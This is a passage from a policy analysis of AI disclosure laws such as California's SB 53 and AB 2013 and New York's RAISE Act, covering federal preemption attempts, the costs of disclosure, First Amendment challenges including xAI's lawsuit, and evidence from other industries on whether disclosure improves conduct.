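Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws have failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. When supporters tried to add a similar measure to a defence bill that autumn, 36 state attorneys general objected in a letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress passed the defence bill without it.

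In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions the order as background to New York's law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

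Three of the main federal bills of late 2026 would add to state laws without overriding stronger ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison by the AI news site Transformer. None had become law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The three proposals differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but would not itself set binding safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see much of what developers now leave out of their public reports. Most of the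 draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

Under SB 53, if the federal government adopts rules on reporting critical safety incidents that are at least as strict as California's, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow those instead. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rules would also violate SB 53. The option covers only incident reports, so SB 53 would still require large developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports.

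## What does disclosure cost in privacy, security, trade secrets and innovation?

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers could disclose much more at "minimal, if any, cost" to privacy, security, trade secrets or innovation. They are probably right about many of the facts they wanted disclosed, such as who tested a model and for how long. Their argument is weaker for training data, for dangers that no earlier model has shown, and for anything that could help someone sue.

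### The Pareto argument

Bommasani and colleagues thought that most developers could still disclose more without giving anything up, though they accepted that the trade-offs companies often describe do exist. In economics, a position is on the "Pareto frontier" if nobody can get more of one good without accepting less of another. The working group "strongly" believed that the AI industry was not on this frontier, because both the technology and its norms were immature.

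Suppose a developer could disclose three facts but currently discloses none. The two goods are public benefit, which starts at 0 points, and commercial secrecy, which starts at 100.

| Disclosure | Gain in public benefit | Loss of secrecy | Running totals (benefit, secrecy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the risks it tests for, which competitors test for too | 10 | 0 | 10, 100 |
| A rough breakdown of customers by industry | 8 | 1 | 18, 99 |
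| The complete recipe for training the model | 4 | 40 | 22, 59 |

A developer that has disclosed nothing can make a first disclosure that helps the public without any loss to itself. After that, the developer must give up some secrecy for each further public benefit.

Only the first disclosure is a Pareto improvement. The second is a very good trade-off, and the third is a bad one. The phrase "minimal, if any" covers both the first and the second, but they need different arguments. The first takes nothing from the developer, so nobody has to weigh competing interests to justify it. To justify the second, somebody has to decide that the public's gain of eight points matters more than the developer's loss of one, and the developer may disagree.

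A company's silence is weak evidence that disclosure would hurt it. In the example, the benefit goes to the public, so the company has little reason to disclose even when doing so would do it no harm. Permission to publish is also hard to get at large companies. In the 2024 Index, Bommasani and colleagues reported that lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives might all have to approve a disclosure.

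### How much could companies disclose cheaply?

The 2024 Index offers some support for the argument. For 96 of the 100 indicators, at least one developer disclosed enough to satisfy the indicator, and for 89, at least two did. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each during a process that took only a few months. The company Writer, for example, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of energy.

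However, the figure of 96 combines the best answers of 14 developers, and a question that is easy for one company may be awkward for another. The average score on data labour rose from 17% to 50% between the first two editions, largely because three developers in the second said they used no outside workers to create or label data. The other 11 averaged 36%. A company that pays such workers badly has more to lose from disclosure than one that uses none.

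IBM's score of 95 in 2025 is better evidence because a single company earned it. But IBM may gain more from openness than a frontier developer would. Wan and colleagues found that the three highest scorers all sold mainly to businesses, and some developers told the Index team in 2024 that they took part because customers asked about transparency. A detailed report may help IBM win a contract, while few people choose a chatbot for its documentation. Selling to businesses does not guarantee openness, though. Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as focused on businesses, finished in the middle group, which averaged 36.

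Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI avoids most of these problems, since both build frontier models and compete closely. In 2025 Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35. Wan and colleagues found only two indicators on which OpenAI scored and Anthropic did not: rewards for reporting flaws, and the policy on keeping and deleting data. So Anthropic must have scored on 13 that OpenAI missed. OpenAI could have had a special reason for secrecy on a few of these, but competition in general is a weak reason to withhold information that its closest competitor has already disclosed.

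The drawbacks of disclosure for companies may also grow as models become more capable. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that more capable models can earn more money, so a company loses more if paperwork delays a release. Such models may also have more dangerous abilities, which a company may be embarrassed to describe. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Disclosure may have become more burdensome, or the company may simply not have made it a priority.

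A disclosure can also be inexpensive because it contains almost no information. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that vague requirements produce token disclosures that achieve nothing, at no cost to developers. OpenAI's very short California statement on training data must have been inexpensive to write. A fair test of the Pareto argument has to consider how much readers learn from disclosures as well as how much companies spend on them.

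### Privacy

Most of the information the working group wanted disclosed does not concern identifiable people. For example, a developer can report how many hours an outside tester had with a model without harming anyone's privacy. Apart from detailed usage data, the only exception Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged was a company's internal training data.

That exception matters most when somebody wants to check a developer's claims. A developer exposes no one by saying that it removed personal information from its training data. But "trust but verify" may compromise privacy, because someone has to search the data to verify the claim, and the data may contain home addresses or medical histories.

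Outside access to training data was the only part of the Index where the average score fell between 2023 and 2024, from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attributed this to the legal risks of revealing data that may include copyrighted, private or illegal material. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, said instead that German copyright law required it to delete training data after use, so it had nothing to share.

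An auditor could search the data on the developer's own computers, before the developer deletes any of it, and publish only the totals. The auditor would still see some personal information, but far fewer people would see it than if the developer published the data. Privacy is therefore a poor reason to withhold a description of training data, though it is a good reason to limit who inspects the data itself.

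### Security

Bommasani and colleagues thought developers could safely publish general information about risks. For specific flaws, their rule was to first warn the people who can fix them. This rule comes from computer security, where keeping flaws secret has generally failed to make systems safe.

The approach works best when one company owns the flaw and can repair it quickly, but flaws in AI models often affect many companies. The working group cited research showing that a jailbreak for one model can work on many others. A researcher who found such a jailbreak might have to warn dozens of developers and the businesses that build on their models, and every extra warning makes a leak more likely. Nobody can force an update onto copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a system for warning everyone affected. It would be useful,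 but its operators would have to decide whom to trust with an unrepaired flaw.

The working group thought publishing general risks was safe "especially if" other models had already demonstrated them. But the public most needs to hear about new dangers, which no other model has demonstrated. If a developer announced that its model can help people evade DNA screening, criminals would learn which model to steal or jailbreak, but DNA manufacturers would also learn that they need to improve their screening. In a case like this, the developer should warn the manufacturers first, disclose the danger publicly once safeguards are in place, and keep the method private.

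### Trade secrets

A company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. Bommasani and colleagues thought a company could also safely give more sensitive information to the government, as long as the government kept it secure.

A regulator can't easily tell what competitors know, and a developer has an obvious reason to say that they know nothing. The regulator could start by checking whether a close competitor has published the same kind of information. If one has, the developer should have to explain why its own case is different. Sometimes it will be different. For instance, a company may have invented an unusual way to filter training data, and a competitor's description of an ordinary filter would not make that invention less valuable.

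SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations doubted that the state could keep these summaries from criminals or foreign adversaries, and they opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Without "ironclad safeguards", they wrote in a letter excerpted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the law could make people less safe.

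They also misread the working group as having warned against this level of disclosure. The passage they quoted is about telling the public the details of specific vulnerabilities. SB 53 has developers send summaries confidentially to a state office, which is close to what the working group recommended for sensitive information. Still, their concern about the state's own security is reasonable. Several commenters on the draft report also questioned whether California had enough technical expertise to regulate AI. The state can reduce the risk by collecting no more than it needs, since a summary of an assessment is less useful to a thief than the full document.

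The business groups also disliked having to justify redactions, and preferred a law that did not require companies to disclose confidential information. This would save companies some work, but readers could not tell whether an omission was necessary or just convenient. Competitors would learn very little from a sentence saying that a company removed a test method for security reasons.

### Innovation and the price of compliance

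Bommasani and colleagues expected little harm to innovation because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. Anthropic made a similar point in its letter supporting SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. It said the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed, such as publishing safety frameworks and system cards. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because a company that already does this work benefits when its competitors have to do it too. But outsiders can easily check that the documents exist.

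In the 2024 Index, however, Bommasani and colleagues found that developers sometimes did not have the information requested and would have found it costly to produce. In a few cases, somebody else had it, such as a computing supplier that knew how much energy the training had used. So the working group's answer is convincing for frameworks and safety tests, which developers need anyway, but less so for energy and downstream use. A law could let developers answer "we do not know" at first, as long as they named whoever did.

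The cost of disclosure is hard to estimate. Neither the working group's answer on innovation nor the committee's analysis of SB 53 gives a dollar figure for developers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which expected to spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyberattacks, and they thought the benefits would probably be far greater. But that system covers critical infrastructure across the country, while SB 53 covers a small number of AI developers, so the estimate is a poor guide to what SB 53 will cost.

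The same compliance cost is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer needs ten full-time specialists to comply, at $400,000 a year each. That $4 million would be 0.8% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, the level above which SB 53's main duties apply, and 40% for a start-up earning $10 million. The true cost could be several times higher without threatening a large company's business, although a delayed release might cost much more than the specialists.

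Legislators reduced the burden of SB 53 before passing it. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Frontier developers below the threshold only have to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

The business groups objected to this threshold because small companies can also build dangerous models. They cited DeepSeek, quoting the working group, which had used the same example to argue against thresholds based on company size. They have a point, because exempting small companies saves them money but leaves the public knowing less about their models. The Pareto argument can't resolve this trade-off.

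Their complaint about penalties is less persuasive. They said a company might have to pay $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. But $1 million is only the maximum, and developers can amend an incident report as they learn more. Still, giving developers time to correct minor errors would do the public little harm.

### Would openness mean fewer lawsuits?

The working group claims that openness protects careful companies in court. If true, this would offset some of the drawbacks of disclosure. The group based this claim mainly on the tobacco industry, whose companies hid what they knew about smoking until litigation exposed it.

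A developer that is sued can use independently verified precautions as evidence that it took reasonable care. Secrecy may not protect it for long, because a court can order it to hand over documents. A jury may also be especially harsh on a company that hid a known danger.

But disclosure can also help plaintiffs, who can't easily sue over a flaw they don't know about. Publishing a promise exposes a developer to accusations of breaking it. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety framework only because the framework was public. In the 2024 Index, developers gave legal exposure as a reason for withholding information about training data, and the copyright suits show that this risk is real.

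The history of tobacco doesn't show whether openness reduces lawsuits. If cigarette companies had been honest earlier, fewer people would have died, but smokers who were already ill might have sued sooner. Comparing how often open and secretive companies are sued would provide much better evidence, but the working group did not do this. Openness may well reduce lawsuits across the industry by preventing harm, while the first companies to be candid face more. If so, the industry would save on litigation, but an individual company would have little reason to disclose first.

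Legislators could give developers less reason to stay quiet about problems by protecting those that report them. The "safe harbor" in the report protects outside researchers, and the working group explicitly distinguished it from proposals to protect developers. But the group also noted that American aviation authorities offer limited immunity from enforcement to encourage people to report safety problems. California could similarly promise not to fine a developer for a flaw the developer found and promptly reported. Anyone injured by the flaw should still be able to sue, so developers would keep some reason to stay quiet.

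### Aligning the rules

Duplicated paperwork costs companies money without giving the public any new information. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024, and a developer whose model is available everywhere could have to fill in a different form for each state. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended that California align its disclosure rules with existing ones, including those of other jurisdictions, "where appropriate".

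Common definitions probably save more work than common deadlines. A developer that meets New York's shorter incident-reporting deadline can send California the same report. But if the two states define an incident differently, lawyers have to decide twice whether the event counts, and engineers may have to collect different facts. SB 53 already avoids some duplication through its allowances for system cards and federal incident rules, and by stopping California's cities and counties from adding their own rules for frontier models.

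California could reduce duplication in training data disclosures too, by accepting the European summary with any missing items added. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would then maintain one document instead of two, and readers would lose no information.

Aligning one state's law with another's can also weaken it. When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act, the maximum fine for breaking its disclosure rules was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53 cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Lower fines don't reduce duplicated paperwork, so the goal of alignment can't justify that change.

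States also learn from each other's experiments. If New York had copied California exactly, it would not have an office that registers large developers and can ask for more reports. A shared form with room for a state's own questions would avoid most of the duplicated work and still allow such experiments.

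## Can a state compel these disclosures under the First Amendment?

A state can probably require developers to publish most of the facts on the working group's list, such as where their data came from and who tested their models. It has a weaker legal case for requiring them to publish opinions, such as how dangerous a model is or why the danger is acceptable. A federal appeals court heard arguments about AB 2013, California's training data law, in November 2026, and its decision should make the limits clearer.

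The First Amendment protects the freedom to stay silent as well as the freedom to speak. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of their collections had gone to charity. The Court reasoned that making people add something to their message changes the message, even when the addition is a fact. A law that makes a developer publish information about its training data raises the same problem.

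Bommasani and colleagues covered this in one short paragraph, added after comments on the draft. They wrote that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" rather than "highly subjective", and if the duty is not "unduly burdensome". This is a fair summary of the most lenient test courts use, but it omits the question they ask first, which is whether the speech is commercial. If it isn't, even a factual disclosure can face the strictest test, as the fundraisers' case shows.

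### Three levels of review

| Test | When courts use it | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates the content of non-commercial speech | The law serves a compelling interest, and no less restrictive rule would do |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law regulates commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
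| *Zauderer* (1985) | The law compels commercial speech that is factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to the state's interest and is not unduly burdensome |

Philip Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe him no fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers to disclose this, because a lawyer has little constitutional interest in leaving such a fact out of an advertisement.

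Under the First Amendment, a disclosure is unduly burdensome when it "effectively rules out" the speech it accompanies, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California noted in a 2023 *Memorandum and Order*. For example, a warning could be so long that it fills the whole advertisement. The cost of preparing a report matters much less, so a developer that objects only to the paperwork is unlikely to win on this point.

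*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the lenient *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply the test because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics', and because abortion is a controversial subject. It found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

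### Reports on hate speech

The most relevant precedent for California is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. It concerned a 2022 law, AB 587, that required large social media companies to report to the state attorney general twice a year. They had to say whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and give figures for the posts they had flagged in each. A company with no definition could say so. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

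X Corp., which owns X (formerly Twitter), asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law while the lawsuit continued. To get one, the company had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win the case. The trial judge denied the request, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had, and that a report can be factual even if its subject is controversial.

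The Ninth Circuit reversed his decision. It thought a platform's terms of service might be commercial speech, but its opinions about those terms and its reasons for them were not. A report on what a company regards as hate speech would reveal its position on a political dispute. When California argued that the law was only a transparency measure, the court asked, "transparency into what?" It then applied strict scrutiny and found that the law demanded more than necessary. For instance, the state could have required a company to say whether it moderated a category of speech, without requiring it to define that category.

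Two other parts of the opinion matter for AI. The court left open whether California could require companies to publish their terms and describe how they enforce them if the law did not single out contested categories. It also rejected the idea that speech is commercial whenever it might help customers choose a product, noting that a state could then make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations.

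### California's climate disclosure laws

The latest ruling on compulsory corporate reports came on 9 November 2026 and concerned two climate laws that Newsom had signed in 2023. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report emissions from their own operations (Scope 1), the energy they buy (Scope 2) and, starting in 2027, suppliers, customers and other indirect sources (Scope 3). SB 261 would make companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years.

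Business groups sued in 2024, and a trial court refused to block either law in August 2025. The Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 that November while it considered the appeal. A year later it allowed the Scope 1 and 2 reports to go ahead, but found that the Scope 3 requirement and SB 261 probably violated the First Amendment. The first reports were due the next day, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

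The result roughly follows the distinction between fact and judgement. A company can calculate the emissions from its own factories and electricity use, but reporting Scope 3 emissions requires estimating what thousands of other businesses and customers do, and reporting financial risk requires predictions. If this reading is right, the ruling supports rules about training data but weakens the legal case for rules about catastrophic risk.

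### xAI's case against the training data law

xAI sued Attorney General Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). As a precaution, the company also published a short summary of its data, which it says gives away no secrets.

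In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that the law deserves strict scrutiny because it makes the company say things it would rather not say. xAI also argues that the law discriminates by viewpoint, since it exempts systems used for security, aircraft and national defence. The viewpoint argument is weak because an exemption for software that flies aircraft depends on what the software does, not on what anyone believes. Finally, xAI argues that the law is too vague to follow because it doesn't define terms such as "dataset" or specify how much detail is enough.

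The trade-secret claim relies instead on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as such property. xAI says the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are valuable because competitors don't know them. Once this information is public, the company can't stop others from using it, so it regards forced publication as a direct seizure.

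xAI argues that it should win even if the courts choose to weigh the circumstances. It began investing in early 2023, a year before anyone introduced the bill, and expected the law to protect its secrets. The company says publication would destroy the secrets' value and mainly benefit competitors, because consumers care about how well a model performs and mostly lack the expertise to judge its data.

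California replied that the law requires only factual, commercial information and no trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

#### The first ruling

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a legal blog, reprints much of his reasoning. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they give people information about a product they might use. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He found no sign that California was trying to influence the models' output.

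The judge was inclined to see the information as factual and uncontroversial, but he chose intermediate scrutiny over the *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win. He also thought the law was probably clear enough, since it lists the information required and xAI itself had used the word "dataset" without difficulty.

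PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported that the trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Requiring more detail seems fair because, although a company would lose a secret by describing it in a public filing, it can ask the court to seal the filing. xAI has also published a summary of Grok's training data under European law, and anything in that summary is no longer secret.

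The ruling on speech looks more vulnerable. Bernal relied on the information's value to people choosing a model, but the Ninth Circuit had said in *X Corp.* that usefulness to customers does not make speech commercial. California can answer that training data, unlike a manager's politics, is an ingredient of the product. The distinction is sensible, but the appeals court would still have to accept it.

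#### The appeal

Supporters of the law want the Ninth Circuit to go further than Bernal did. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups compared the summaries to ingredient lists and nutrition labels, and argued for the *Zauderer* test, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually argues for stronger protection of speech, also sided with the state. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute says courts should review laws leniently when they help accurate information about products reach the public.

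The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. xAI argued in its last brief that even a partial list of sources could tell competitors which data to collect. Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime, but developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary protection, so the case could continue for years after the ruling.

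California's answer to the trade-secret claim could weaken its First Amendment defense. The state says that developers need to give only high-level descriptions, but intermediate scrutiny requires the law to do some real good, and Bernal noted that the evidence might eventually show that such summaries are of limited use to consumers. OpenAI's very short summary would help xAI make that point. A law that required a few specific facts, such as the names of the largest sources, would be easier to defend as useful but more vulnerable to the trade-secret claim.

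### How each area would fare

Testing before release is probably the legally safest subject for compulsory disclosure. The evaluator's name, the hours of access, who paid and the number of test questions are facts about a product that people can use. It is riskier to require a developer to state a conclusion, such as what evidence would have changed its mind.

Most questions about training data are factual too, such as whether a developer bought, licensed or crawled it. A state would have more trouble requiring developers to say whether their data is biased, because people disagree about what counts as bias, much as they do about hate speech.

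For usage disclosures, it matters who has to report. A host that counts queries on its own computers is like a company that measures its own emissions. A developer that had to estimate what strangers do with its open-weight model would be closer to a company estimating its Scope 3 emissions. The working group preferred to collect figures from hosts for practical reasons, and the climate ruling gives legislators a constitutional reason to do the same.

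Security disclosures can be factual, such as whether staff need a second person's approval to copy a model's weights. But SB 53 asks about unreleased weights, and nobody can buy an unreleased model, so it is harder to argue that describing how those weights are protected is commercial speech. California could reply that customers choose a company as well as a model, and want one that can protect its technology. It could also avoid some arguments about opinion by asking which attackers a company designed its defences to stop, rather than which attackers those defences would stop.

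A safety framework contains both facts about how a developer runs its business, namely its thresholds and the safeguards it uses, and the developer's opinion on whether those safeguards are enough.

### The hardest case

SB 53's requirement that large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments is the best example of a disclosure rule that a court might uphold or strike down.

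A company challenging the rule could argue that nobody can measure the chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths. Experts disagree about how near such dangers are, and how seriously to take them has become a political question. The law makes every large developer discuss that question publicly, using the state's definition of catastrophe, and even a developer that reports finding no serious risk is taking a side. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that companies only had to report positions they already held. It has now found a requirement to publish reports on climate-related financial risk probably unconstitutional as well. California also has less restrictive options, such as asking only for test scores or testing the models itself.

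California could answer that developers report which tests they ran on their own products and what they found, much as drug companies report side effects, and that the state doesn't tell them what to conclude. Whether a model can help someone make a virus is a technical question, and far less partisan than what counts as hate speech. The state also has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in helping people choose a social network. California did not argue in *X Corp.* that its law could survive strict scrutiny, but it could at least make a serious argument that SB 53 would.

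California seems to have the better argument on requiring disclosure of the tests and their results, and the company on requiring disclosure of its overall verdict. Cautious legislators can require the results, the threshold and the decision to release the model, and leave the verdict optional. Outside experts can draw their own conclusions from good evidence, which limits what readers lose.

If courts also protected a company's reasons, states would lose the most valuable part of a safety case, the explanation of why a risk is acceptable. That explanation is the part that most resembles the "reasons" the Ninth Circuit protected in *X Corp.* A company could use the same argument to challenge SB 53's requirement that it justify changes to its safety framework. A state that wants full safety cases may do better to ask for them confidentially. The First Amendment problem would remain, but a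 company that explains itself to a regulator does not have to take a public position. States can also require safety cases from companies that want to sell them AI services, although the Constitution limits the conditions they can place on public contracts too.

If a court struck down the rule on risk assessments, the rest of SB 53 could survive. California courts normally keep the valid parts of a law that has a severability clause, which tells them to treat its provisions separately. The Ninth Circuit sent *X Corp.* back to the trial court to decide whether the challenged provisions could be separated from the rest of the law in that case.

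### Who might sue next

No company appears to have challenged SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act on free-speech grounds. The developers most likely to sue have little reason to, since Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI has asked California to make it stricter. A trade association may be more likely to bring a challenge. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted SB 53 amended and was among the groups that sued over the climate laws. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks xAI's suit is worth following because its arguments could reappear in challenges to other AI laws. Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind the federal courts in New York, so courts could uphold one state's law and strike down the other's, even though the two are so similar.

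The federal government could also get involved. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI in a free-speech case against Minnesota, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). The Minnesota law bans AI tools that create realistic nude images of real people. A judge refused to block it in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI appealed, and in October gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that it had stopped enforcement. The case is weak evidence about whether SB 53 would survive, because a ban on a product feature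 raises different questions from a duty to publish, but it shows that the Justice Department is willing to take an AI company's side against a state.

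## Does disclosure make companies safer or more accountable?

Disclosure has improved companies' conduct in some other industries, mostly where the published facts were simple and people could use them against companies that did badly. It has made AI companies somewhat more accountable, because journalists, regulators and lawyers have used what developers published. There is much less evidence that it has made them safer. The clearest changes of 2026 came after accidents, the worst of which OpenAI learned about from the victim.

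### From a published fact to better conduct

Disclosure has an effect only if someone reads the information, understands it and can act on it. The company then has to respond by improving its conduct, though rewording the document may be cheaper.

The "race to the top" that Bommasani and colleagues predicted depends on all of these steps. Visible lapses may attract scrutiny, but scrutiny only matters if it harms the company, for example by driving away customers or investors or leading to a lawsuit. Apart from lawsuits, the working group said little about what that harm would be.

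Customers are unlikely to put much pressure on AI developers. The working group noted that people can't meaningfully "opt out" of AI's effects on society once it is widely used. Unlike a diner who avoids a dirty restaurant, a person who refuses to use a chatbot can still be harmed by one, for example if a hacker uses it to attack their hospital.

### Transparency washing

Some critics think disclosure can make things worse by taking the place of stronger rules. Zalnieriute (2021), in *“Transparency-Washing” in the Digital Age*, argued that technology companies promote transparency to divert attention from what they owe the public and keep debate on "procedural micro-issues" that are unlikely to change the companies' legal or political position. In a later chapter, *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, she similarly argued that regulators and scholars had ignored the exploitation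 of workers and the dominance of American technology companies. The working group said nothing about data workers' pay, which gives her argument some support.

The working group gave three short examples of rules that reduced danger while letting an industry thrive: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belt requirements. These examples also support her case, because none of the rules works mainly through disclosure. Regulators review a pesticide's toxicity, and California's building code limits a step to 7.5 inches high. The federal government has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, and its road safety agency estimates that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. That number would probably be lower if carmakers had only had to disclose whether their cars had seat belts.

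In response to this objection, Bommasani and colleagues proposed making disclosures public, so that governments, the media, civil society groups and academics can all put pressure on a company. They also proposed that policymakers have "a concrete plan of action" for analysing the information and basing later decisions on it.

The second answer is better because it takes into account that someone has to act on the information. But the working group did not write such a plan, and SB 53 has only parts of one, such as an annual report on incidents. A complete plan might require a named agency to decide, within 30 days of a developer reporting a failed safeguard, whether the model can stay on the market. Without a step like that, a company can disclose a serious problem and carry on as before while complying fully with the law.

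### Evidence from other industries

Restaurant hygiene grades are perhaps the best-known success of disclosure, but part of that success is now in doubt. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

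Daniel Ho, who later advised the California working group, re-examined the illness figures with two colleagues in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness there would have fallen afterwards anyway. Illness fell in the same way in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but there is no longer good evidence that they kept people out of hospital.

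The Toxics Release Inventory seems to have been more successful. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry.

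This is good evidence that disclosure changed behaviour, because the comparison within industries rules out many other explanations. It isn't conclusive, since a company with an unusually bad year might have improved anyway. The factories also report their own figures, which De Marchi and Hamilton checked against readings from government air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006). They found that large reported falls did not always match the readings, so some of the reported improvement may not have happened.

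Other disclosures fail because almost nobody reads them. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that such failures are normal. They said lawmakers keep requiring disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, while the public has neither the time nor the knowledge to use it.

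Their argument applies less well to documents with expert readers. Very few ChatGPT users will read a system card, but a few specialists can read it and tell everyone else what they found, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's safety framework. A comparison with restaurant grades suggests that AI disclosure is more likely to fail at the later steps.

| Step | Restaurant grade | AI system card |
|---|---|---|
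| Someone reads it | Customers see it on their way in | Specialists, journalists and competitors read it |
| They understand it | It is a single letter | A score may depend on test conditions that the card does not give |
| They can act on it | They can eat elsewhere | They can complain, sue or ask for a new law, all of which take time |
| The company responds | It can clean the kitchen | It can improve the safeguards, or change what it promises |

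### Did the Index change companies?

There is some evidence that publicity can improve an AI product. Bommasani and colleagues cite two audits of facial recognition in the 2024 Index. The first, in 2017, found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested these systems along with systems from Amazon and Kairos. The gaps had narrowed considerably in the original three, but the Amazon and Kairos systems had gaps about as large as those found in the first audit.

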